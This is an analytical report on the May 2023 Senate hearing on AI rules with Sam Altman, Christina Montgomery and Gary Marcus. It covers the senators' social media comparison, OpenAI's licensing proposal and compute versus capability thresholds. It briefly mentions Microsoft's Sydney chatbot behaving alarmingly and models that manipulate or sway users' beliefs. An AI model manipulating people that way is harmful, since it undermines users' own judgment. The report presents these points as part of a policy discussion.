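# The May 2023 Senate hearing on AI regulation with Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus

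## The hearing, its witnesses and why it was called

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", where it questioned three witnesses about what rules, if any, Congress should write for AI. They were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. Much of the attention went to Altman. Axios' *OpenAI's Altman to testify at Senate hearing next week* (2023) announced his first public appearance on Capitol Hill, and Fortune (2025) credited the testimony with making him a global figure.

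### What a hearing can and cannot do

A congressional hearing does not make law. Members question witnesses in public, the government publishes a transcript, and the committee may later use the material to draft a bill or to press a company or an agency. A bill normally has to win a committee vote, at a separate meeting called a markup, before it can pass the Senate and the House and go to the president for signature. The senators took no votes at the 16 May hearing. The week before, as Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said in his opening remarks, the committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, all by unanimous roll call.

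A committee can subpoena witnesses, though Blumenthal, the chair, spoke of inviting people to this series of hearings. The Judiciary Committee customarily puts witnesses under oath. Knowingly lying to Congress about a material fact is a federal crime even without an oath, and lying under oath can also be charged as perjury. A witness who testifies in favour of a law is still free to oppose it later.

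The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals mainly with data privacy and the legal duties of technology companies. In March 2023 it held a hearing on regulating those companies, after the Supreme Court heard two cases about online platforms' liability for violent content, according to Gibson Dunn's *"Oversight of AI" and "Artificial Intelligence in Government" Hearings* (2023), a law firm's summary for clients. Other committees also had a role in AI policy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out that a national privacy law would need the Commerce Committee as well. The Senate's Homeland Security committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI the same day as the Altman hearing, and Senator Alex Padilla of California went back and forth between the two. That committee had started its series on 8 March, so the Altman hearing was the first in Blumenthal's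 series but not the first in Congress.

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been his state's attorney general for twenty years and a federal prosecutor, and he told the witnesses that he had spent most of his career in enforcement. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the panel. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), called him a co-chair, which was not his formal title, although he and Blumenthal had agreed to hold more hearings.

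### The state of AI in spring 2023

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The finished model answers a question by predicting its reply one fragment at a time. Developers usually add a further stage, in which people rate sample answers, to get the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Nothing in the basic procedure checks a sentence against the facts, so the model can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. These false statements are called hallucinations. "Generative AI" is the wider name for systems that produce text, images or sound.

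OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, O'Brien (2023) described how teachers' panic about homework had widened within months into worries about falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Soon after GPT-4 came out, researchers and technology figures published an open letter, which Marcus signed, asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In early May the White House called in Altman and the heads of other AI companies, and federal agencies promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection law against harmful AI products.

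Europe was further along in regulating AI. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed an AI Act that would sort uses of AI by risk and ban a few. Five days before the Senate hearing, two committees of the European Parliament approved an amended draft that added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would attempt anything as sweeping.

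Blumenthal described the hearing as the start of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". He held it partly because he wanted the United States to take the lead, having conceded that Europe was ahead on social media, and partly because he regretted that Congress had done so little about social media. Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the public had barely heard of the technology.

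### The witnesses and their interests

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was president of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, from 2014 to 2019. He told the subcommittee that a nonprofit governed OpenAI, and he told Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana that he held no equity in the company and was paid enough for health insurance. But Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into the Bing search engine, and OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT subscribers and from businesses that paid to build on its models. Rules for the most capable models would apply to OpenAI first, but also to anyone trying to catch up with it, so the company could gain or lose from them depending on how Congress wrote them. Altman had dinner with dozens of lawmakers the evening before the hearing.

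Montgomery came from IBM, an older company that sells AI tools to other businesses and has little direct contact with consumers, as she explained in her prepared statement (Montgomery (2023), *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*). A week before the hearing, IBM had announced a new set of these tools called watsonx. She had been corporate secretary to IBM's board and co-chaired its internal AI ethics board. She also sat on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission and on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. A law aimed at particular uses of AI would let IBM go on building and selling general tools without a permit. It would still burden IBM, because she named credit and hiring among the uses needing stricter rules, and IBM sells to the sort of companies that do those things.

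Marcus was an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had spent years arguing that systems of this kind were unreliable. His companies were Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and Robust.AI. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) noted that he had gone on to lead Uber's AI labs. By his own account, he shifted from writing mainly about technical questions to working on policy in February 2023, after Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney and kept it on the market despite its alarming behaviour. He did not represent a large AI company, but he had a reputation as a sceptic and, as TechCrunch observed, a rising public profile, with a newsletter and a podcast. He asked, among other things, for a larger role for independent scientists, a group that included him.

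No witness represented Google, Microsoft or Meta, or artists, workers or people harmed by AI systems. Blumenthal said he would invite other industry leaders to later hearings. The subcommittee met again on 25 July to discuss principles for regulation, as part of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) series, and on 12 September to discuss legislation, with witnesses including Brad Smith of Microsoft.

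### A cloned voice, then seven minutes each

The session began at 10 a.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Blumenthal announced "some introductory remarks" and then played a recording of a voice that sounded like his. The voice warned of technology outpacing regulation, the exploitation of personal data, disinformation, deepening inequality, biased algorithms and a lack of transparency that undermines public trust. "This is not the future we want," it concluded.

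Then he told the room that neither the voice nor the words were his. Voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing. He had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and he read out its answer, which praised his strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. He thanked Altman for the endorsement. His point was that it would have been really frightening if he had asked for, and received, "an endorsement of Ukraine surrendering or Vladimir Putin's leadership".

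The demonstration was dramatic and effective in showing how easily someone could fake a senator. But it did not clearly separate two technologies, text generation and voice cloning. A person can write a paragraph praising Putin without a language model. The imagined case was frightening because the voice was convincing, and Blumenthal did not say whose software had made it. He also did not report trying the Putin request on ChatGPT, so the audience did not learn whether the model would have refused. Blumenthal called ChatGPT's account of its reasons "apparent reasoning". The word "apparent" was apt because a language model generates an explanation of its answer in the same way as it generates the answer, and the explanation need not describe what happened inside the program.

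Hawley spoke next and asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Durbin then admitted that the Senate was designed to slow things down. Senator Lindsey Graham, the full committee's ranking Republican, gave up his turn to speak so that he could hear the witnesses. They took the oath and read short statements, starting with Altman, followed by Montgomery and then Marcus.

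Thirteen senators attended, including nine of the subcommittee's eleven members. The other four, Durbin, Graham, Cory Booker of New Jersey and Peter Welch of Vermont, came from the full committee. Nine of the thirteen were Democrats. Each senator had seven minutes for questions, and Blumenthal, Hawley and Booker had a second turn at the end. Seven minutes was little time to question three witnesses on a technical subject, particularly when senators used some of it to talk. Graham left Altman one minute for the military uses of AI, and Blackburn ran out of time just as Altman was starting to answer her on privacy. The time limit often prevented follow-up questions when a witness gave a general answer, and the next senator usually changed the subject. Blumenthal closed the hearing at 12:54 p.m.

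### The record and its layers

The official text of the hearing is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024, S. Hrg. 118-037). It differs slightly from quotations that circulated in 2023. For instance, Gibson Dunn quoted Blumenthal as saying that Congress has "the same choice when we face social media", but in the official text he uses the past tense, which better suits an admission of failure. The official text also has minor errors, such as Padilla reminding Montgomery that she said "AI is not you", when she had said that AI is not new.

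The spoken hearing takes up roughly the first 56 pages of a record that runs past 1,480. The witnesses' prepared statements follow, which they shortened or reworked for delivery. Montgomery's prepared statement explicitly rejected a six-month pause, but when she delivered it she said only that there was no need to "slam the brakes on innovation". She did not discuss the pause itself until Hawley asked about it near the end, when she doubted that it was practical.

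Answers for the record are witnesses' written replies, sent after a hearing, to senators' written questions. Durbin and Blumenthal sent questions to all three witnesses, Kennedy to Altman and Marcus, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had not attended, to Altman alone. Montgomery replied on 5 June (Montgomery (2023), *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*), Marcus on 13 June (Marcus (2023), *Replies to Senate Queries*) and Altman on 22 June (Altman (2023), *Questions for the Record*). Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Witnesses have time to draft written replies and take legal advice, so these replies are a better guide to an employer's settled position than remarks made under questioning, though they show less about how a witness responds when pressed.

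Blumenthal also left the record open for a week and entered material from outside contributors who did not testify. They included the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists; the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter; Stability AI, a maker of open image models; a member of the union at Google's parent company; and Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group, which urged senators to be optimistic about AI. One report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 pages.

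### Three proposals

Altman asked for a rule requiring developers to hold a revocable government license to build or release AI models whose capabilities exceed a set threshold. Montgomery asked for what IBM calls precision regulation, which would govern specific uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. Marcus wanted independent scientists to review AI systems before companies released them widely, and a government agency that could recall them afterwards.

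## The senators' comparison with social media

Blumenthal's regret about social media was one of his reasons for holding the hearing, and the subject came up throughout the session. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's published transcript, nine of the thirteen senators mentioned social media by name, most of them as a failure that Congress should not repeat with AI. They broadly agreed about the failure but drew quite different lessons from it, and Altman told them that AI needed a different response.

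### What Congress had failed to do

The United States has no general law on what companies may do with personal data. A 1998 act restricts the collection of information from children under 13, but adults rely on state laws and on federal rules for particular industries. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pointed this out to Altman, who agreed that a national law would be good. Blackburn wanted a federal standard that would override state laws on the same subject. Several senators were encouraged to hear AI companies ask for rules, but Congress had failed to act on data privacy even though, according to Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, the industry had been asking for a law.

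Congress had also not given outside researchers access to the platforms' data. Anyone can read a public post, but only the company can see which posts its ranking algorithm showed to whom. Coons, Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana had a bill to open up this information, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Coons said that social media had caused serious harms "that we don't fully understand", but a few minutes later he spoke of its "demonstrably harmful impacts" on recent elections. If researchers could not get the data, senators had less evidence about the size of the damage than their confidence suggested.

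Blumenthal gave harm to children as the main result of Congress's failure, and Durbin said child protection had waited almost two decades for attention. Durbin was proud of four bills, including his own STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act, which Senator Dick Durbin's office (2023) described the next day as a way to support victims and make platforms more accountable. The four also included the EARN IT Act and the SHIELD Act, which dealt with the exploitation of private explicit images and, as the advocacy group Issue One noted, covered adults too. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan Child Safety Bill Moves Ahead After Senate Panel Vote* counted three bills on the day of the STOP CSAM vote, so Durbin, who placed all four votes in one week, was probably combining two meetings.

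### Different lessons from the same history

Blumenthal's lesson from social media was that Congress should act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Yet earlier in the speech he had listed harms that were already happening, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud. His argument works better for the larger harms he expected, such as the loss of millions of jobs, which he called perhaps his biggest nightmare. He also told AI companies not to wait for Congress, because many social media platforms had done too little voluntarily.

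Where Blumenthal had described a missed chance, Durbin said the government had looked at a new industry and chosen to "give them some breathing space and see what happens". He said it did this partly through Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. He was unhappy with the result and wanted standards at the start this time. But because the Senate is designed to move slowly, he was not sure that Congress had the speed or the expertise to set them.

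Coons most wanted Congress to act quickly. He said it could not afford to be as late in regulating generative AI as it had been with social media, because the consequences, good and bad, would be orders of magnitude greater. He offered no evidence for that scale. Larger stakes also do not by themselves favour haste, since a bad law would do more damage too. Kennedy, who did not use the social media comparison, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it enthusiastically and badly.

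Like Coons, Welch thought Congress had been late to regulate social media. He had concluded that it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology", so he wanted a standing commission to deal with both social media and AI. The year before, he had introduced a bill in the House to create one, and he planned to bring it back with Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado. Booker mentioned that effort with approval and called the failure to regulate social media very destructive.

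Padilla made the narrowest and probably the most practical comparison. He said that social media companies had invested too little in moderating content in languages other than English, and that many Americans prefer to communicate in another language. He was "deeply concerned about repeating social media's failure" in AI. Altman answered that GPT-4 performed well in many languages and that OpenAI had worked with Iceland's government to include Icelandic. Montgomery said that IBM's models were available in many languages. Neither witness addressed moderation. A model can write fluent Spanish and still refuse fewer dangerous requests in Spanish than in English, and Padilla did not get to ask whether anyone had measured this.

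Marcus embraced the comparison most openly of the witnesses. "We acted too slowly with social media," he said, and "many unfortunate decisions got locked in, with lasting consequence." Lock-in is a better reason for early rules than lateness alone. Once a company's revenue and its users' habits depend on a design, changing it costs far more than it would have at the start, and the company has more money to resist the change.

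### Altman's objection

When Durbin said he was unhappy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman agreed, saying, "Me, either." He objected to the comparison later, in answer to Klobuchar, who was worried about false information in the coming elections. She had asked ChatGPT for a tweet saying that there were long lines at a polling place, a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and telling voters where to go instead. ChatGPT made up an address, 1234 Elm Street.

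Altman replied that "this is not social media" and needed a different response, though he found the comparison tempting. People use ChatGPT to produce content more efficiently. They can edit the draft, check it or ask for another, and nobody else sees it until they post it. Altman called this a "single-player experience". He said OpenAI could act when content was generated, by having the model refuse some requests and by watching for anyone who generated many such tweets, even if a single one was harmless.

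Altman was right that ChatGPT lacked the feature that made social media so hard to govern, a feed that carries one user's post to millions of others. But he also granted that its output "still then spreads through social media or other ways". Chatbots therefore add to the existing problem for elections, because they make false posts easier to write and the platforms that Congress had not regulated distribute them. OpenAI's monitoring also reaches only people who use OpenAI's service. Klobuchar replied that there would be other platforms, and no company monitors people who run an open model on their own computers.

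### How far the comparison holds

The comparison holds well for speed. ChatGPT had been public for less than six months, and Marcus repeatedly worried about products that reach 100 million people before anyone outside the company has reviewed them. Social networks grew the same way, and hundreds of millions of people depended on them by the time legislators understood them.

The comparison also holds for concentration, although the cause differs. People join the social network their friends already use, so the biggest keeps growing. In AI, the barrier is cost. Altman told Booker that only a few companies would be able to train the most capable models because of the resources required. He saw some advantage in that, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. Booker noted that Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Google was backing Anthropic, a rival developer, so some of the new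 power was going to companies that were already powerful.

In 2023, talk of AI products designed for engagement, meaning to keep people using them, was more a warning than a description of existing products. Hawley imagined models trained on the personal data that platforms collect "supercharging that war for attention". Altman pointed out that OpenAI did not depend on advertising.

The comparison fails because social networks and chatbots differ in who creates the content. Users write what appears on a social network and the company ranks and displays it, whereas a chatbot's words come from a system its developer trained. Marcus told Graham that there was "a fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". Altman had used the differences between the two technologies to argue for a different response. Marcus's distinction supports one, but it makes the developer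 more answerable than a platform. Developers also lack the excuse platforms have always had, that they cannot check everything strangers post.

Outsiders depend even more on AI developers for evidence than they did on social media platforms, because bad advice in a private chat leaves no public trace. A false post on a social network is usually visible to somebody who can report it, and researchers can count copies of it. Researchers' lack of access may therefore be the social media failure that applies most directly to AI.

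### What Congress did afterwards

At first, Durbin's optimism about his committee looked justified. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a fifth child-safety bill, the REPORT Act, which it credited to Blackburn and Ossoff, both of whom had questioned Altman. In June 2023 Durbin told the full Senate that all five bills had come out of committee unanimously (Congressional Record, 2023). The REPORT Act became law in May 2024. It requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement to a national clearing house, and to keep the reported material for a year instead of 90 days, according to *SIGNED INTO LAW*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. These duties help investigators but do not require platforms to change their design.

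The STOP CSAM Act fared worse. It had not passed when the two-year Congress ended, so it had to be reintroduced. The committee approved the new version unanimously in June 2025, as Hawley's office announced in *Senate Committee Unanimously Advances Hawley, Durbin Bill Stopping Child Sex Abuse Materials* (2025). In November 2026, a Hawley and Durbin bill with the same aim, letting victims sue platforms that recklessly facilitated their abuse, was in a pending package of amendments to the annual defence bill. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Durbin, who was about to retire and said he had "a few weeks left" in the Senate, was urging Congress to pass it.

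Blumenthal and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act, the only child-safety bill Blumenthal named at the hearing, has come closer than most to changing how platforms work. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety when they stem from features like endless scrolling. The Senate passed a version in 2024, combined with privacy rules for minors, but it did not become law. Durbin called the Senate vote overwhelming in the *Durbin Statement on Senate Passage of Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act*. On 29 June 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, without the duty of care.

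Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the dispute over the House bill, which asks platforms for "reasonable policies" against dangers including violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales. Most of these are harms that other people do to children online, while the Senate's list also covers the effects of the product itself. Supporters of the House bill said it left states free to pass stricter laws. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that it would protect companies in lawsuits, and free speech groups objected that it gave the government too much power over how online services work. Blumenthal and Blackburn, in the *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), called it a "pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". In August a Senate committee voted unanimously to send the two senators' bill to the floor. Hagen (2026),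 in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

The Senate's slow design, which Durbin had blamed, explains only part of this. Getting the two chambers to agree has been harder than getting attention or even votes in the Senate. The Senate passed the 2024 bill, and in March 2026 it passed an extension of the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers without objection, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In January 2026 it also passed a bill to let people sue over intimate deepfakes, which the House had not taken up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp.

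A general privacy law is further off. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that a House Republican proposal was stuck in committee in 2026 with no timetable, and that neither party in the Senate treated privacy law as an immediate priority. Most discussion of privacy had moved into the debate over children.

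Congress later passed two notable laws on online platforms that nobody had proposed at the hearing. A 2024 act required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The second law addresses a harm from AI, but Congress wrote it after such images had already spread.

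By December 2026 Congress had largely repeated the mistake that Blumenthal described. It had passed no general law on AI, and chatbots' harms to children had become a subject of hearings, as social media's had earlier. Legislators were addressing chatbots and social media together. The House package would require parental controls for chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the Senate committee's August measures also covered chatbots. States had meanwhile written their own AI laws, and the White House was trying to get Congress to override some of them, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

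## OpenAI's proposal for a licensing agency

Altman wanted the government to license the developers of the most capable AI models, and he, Marcus, Graham and Welch all came to agree that a new agency should be involved. This gave senators who doubted that Congress could keep up with AI an alternative. Altman's opening statement did not mention an agency and suggested only that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capabilities. Marcus was the first witness to call for a new body, when he told Durbin that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization for AI. Graham then put the idea to Altman directly.

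### Graham's nuclear power plant

Graham named three time-tested ways of protecting consumers from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. AI had no statute of its own, and he was unhappy that social media companies had escaped lawsuits, so he spent most of his time on agencies. He gave the example of nuclear power plants, which nobody can build on a whim because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them and controls how companies build them.

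Graham asked Altman whether "these tools you're creating" should need a license. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress, which should be easy to create". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus agreed. Montgomery did not, because IBM preferred to build on existing regulators. Graham also asked whether developers would have a reason to behave if an agency could put a company out of business by taking away its license. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied.

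Within a few minutes, Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should issue licenses to AI developers and be able to take them away. They did not discuss what a developer would have to prove to get a license. Nuclear regulators know fairly clearly what they want to prevent, and the plants they license stay in one place. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and its developer discovers many of its abilities only after training it.

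Welch returned to the comparison near the end, saying nobody should build "an AI system" without a license and independent testing. Altman called it a great analogy. Taken literally, Welch's version would cover even a spam filter, whereas Altman's proposal depended on exempting most AI systems.

### From application to withdrawal

Altman gave his most concise account of the proposal in response to Senator Kennedy. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that Congress was uninformed about AI but eager to regulate it, and that a "berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" could kill everyone, intentionally or not. He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, "two or three reforms, regulations, if any", that they would adopt as "queen or king for a day".

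Altman proposed three reforms. The first was a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can revoke licenses and ensures that developers comply with safety standards. The second was a set of safety standards built around dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The third was independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

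The word "effort" leaves open whether the license would apply to a company, a training run or a finished model. Altman's opening statement referred to "development and release", which suggests that a developer might need permission twice, once before training a model and again before offering it to the public. A company license, like a bank's charter, would let the holder train several models under one approval, while a license for each model would require a new decision from the agency every time, which could delay each launch.

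Altman's answers for the record gave a little more detail about what license holders would have to do. They could have to assess a model's risks before deployment and adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards", where security mainly means keeping outsiders from stealing the model. Altman noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

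Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the agency's rules. Altman, whose own company the agency would regulate, replied, "I love my current job," and offered to send recommendations for other people.

The plan says least about withdrawing a license. Altman did not say what would justify withdrawal, who would hear an appeal, or what would happen to businesses that had built products on the developer's model. Withdrawal would also be much less effective against developers that publish their models for anyone to download. OpenAI runs its most powerful models on its own and Microsoft's computers and sells access to them, as Altman explained in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), so an agency could order it to switch a model off. If a developer has published a model, the agency could stop it from releasing another, but people would still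 have the copies they had downloaded.

### Three versions in five weeks

The prepared statement, the spoken testimony and the written answers of 22 June do not describe quite the same scheme.

| | Prepared statement | Spoken testimony | Answers of 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Licensing or registration | Licensing and testing | Registration, disclosure and licensing |
| Models covered | Those above a "crucial threshold of capabilities" | Those above a capability threshold, but not current models | Future models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe |
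| Who runs it | The government, with standards from a process open to many groups | A new agency | Not specified |
| Pressure to comply | "Incentives for full compliance" | The agency can withdraw the license | Not specified |

Altman's prepared statement proposed licensing or registration. Registration requires a developer only to tell the government what it is building, while licensing requires it to wait for permission, which the government can refuse. Congress could therefore have satisfied the statement with registration alone, without giving any official the power to stop a model. In his spoken testimony, Altman left out registration and accepted licensing whenever a senator offered it.

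In his written answers, Altman again proposed registration, this time alongside licensing, and added disclosure, which he said would give policymakers the visibility they needed to design good rules. He wanted any such system to protect the information that companies handed over. His description of the scheme did not mention a new agency or the withdrawal of licenses, the two points on which Graham had pressed him. He gave Kennedy and Durbin the same paragraphs, so this was probably OpenAI's considered wording rather than an oversight. The written proposal was milder than his testimony under oath but did not contradict it.

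Altman had already limited the proposal to future models at the hearing, in his reply to Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii. She could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cope with the "vastness of this game-changing tool", and she asked whether he meant something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. She gave examples of things AI could already do, such as a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread widely online. Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images, and Hirono pointed out that this did not require an entire licensing scheme. He agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He was not sure how long it would take to get there.

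This is hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier answer to Graham. When Graham asked about licensing the tools Altman was creating, Altman said yes without qualification, which implied that ChatGPT would need a license. The scheme would not have covered most of the harms that senators raised that morning, including false election information, copied songs and cloned voices. For those, Altman relied on separate rules, existing law and the companies' own policies.

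### Compute or capability

A law that requires licenses for only some models must define which ones. Ossoff asked Altman to "take a stab" at the definition, and Altman described two ways to do it.

Altman described two ways to decide which models need a license. The easier was a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Any developer training a model with more compute than the law specified would need a license. The threshold would have to change over time, and could go down "as we discover more efficient algorithms". Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he said was harder but "more accurate". The law would list certain capabilities, and any model that had them would need a license, however its developer had built it. Pressed for examples, Altman first offered to follow up in writing, then named two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people into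 changing their behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents.

A major practical advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Its unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating compute using only the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on).

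Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. To predict the next token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The other numbers come from OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which reports that GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

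6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

The sum leaves out attention, which typically takes less than a tenth of the total calculation for models like these. The omission hardly matters when the lines in question are ten times apart.

Later rules in the EU and the United States used training compute as a first filter, but neither created a licensing regime. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times GPT-3's total. Crossing that threshold triggers duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 asked developers to report information to the government above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times GPT-3's total. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order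 as revoked.

Advocates of stricter control have not agreed on a compute threshold either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, some of which specify a level of training compute for licensing or monitoring. These levels range from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest would have covered GPT-3 and a smaller version with about 13 billion parameters, which took 2.31 × 10²² operations to train.

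### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months. They based the estimate on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023.

If that pace continued after the hearing, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve about five times in the nearly 43 months between May 2023 and December 2026, falling by a factor of about 34. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in May 2023 could then be matched in December 2026 with about 3 × 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the same period, the longest halving time gives a factor of about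 8 and the shortest a factor of about 700. Even at the slow end, a developer could match the models that a compute threshold written into a 2023 statute was meant to catch while staying well below it.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold, but he warns that the data behind all such figures are poor.

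Some of the saving also comes from larger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the usual count of training compute includes only the small model's share. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities using 3 per cent of the compute.

The five halvings may overstate how much a small laboratory working far below the line gains from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes in how developers design and train models, and both help more in larger training runs. This result rests on small experiments extrapolated to much larger models. Even if it is right, it concerns how the gains are distributed and does not make a fixed line safe.

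Developers can also shift computation from training to use by letting a finished model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that requires 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. The European and American rules both count only the computation used in training.

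Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A fixed compute threshold that misses efficient small models therefore also covers a growing number of large ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10²⁵ operations at about 30 in April 2025, with a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. By then, a threshold meant for a handful of companies would apply to many of the businesses Altman wanted to spare.

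Altman had told Ossoff that the threshold could go "up or down". A threshold meant to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to fall as training becomes cheaper, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, while one meant to cover only the leading companies has to rise with their spending. Altman seems to have had both aims. His biological example describes a fixed danger, but his written answers refer to the "most highly capable" models, a group that changes every few months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, and notes that the Act lets the Commission change the number but gives no formula for it.

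### The trouble with capabilities

A capability threshold avoids this problem, because a dangerous ability is equally dangerous whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations to produce. But it has other difficulties, starting with Altman's first example, persuasion. Hawley had asked earlier about AI and elections, and Altman had called the models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his "areas of greatest concern". Marcus had then cited an unpublished paper reporting that language models with opinions change their users' views. If existing models could already sway people, a persuasion threshold would have put them in the licensing regime immediately, contrary to what Altman told Hirono. A law would need to specify how much persuasion, of whom, and compared with what, since advertisements also persuade people.

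The other difficulty with a capability threshold is timing, because a model can't be tested until it exists. An agency could use the threshold to control release but not, by itself, to decide who may start training. For that, the agency would need to forecast the model's capabilities, and the most obvious basis for a forecast is compute.

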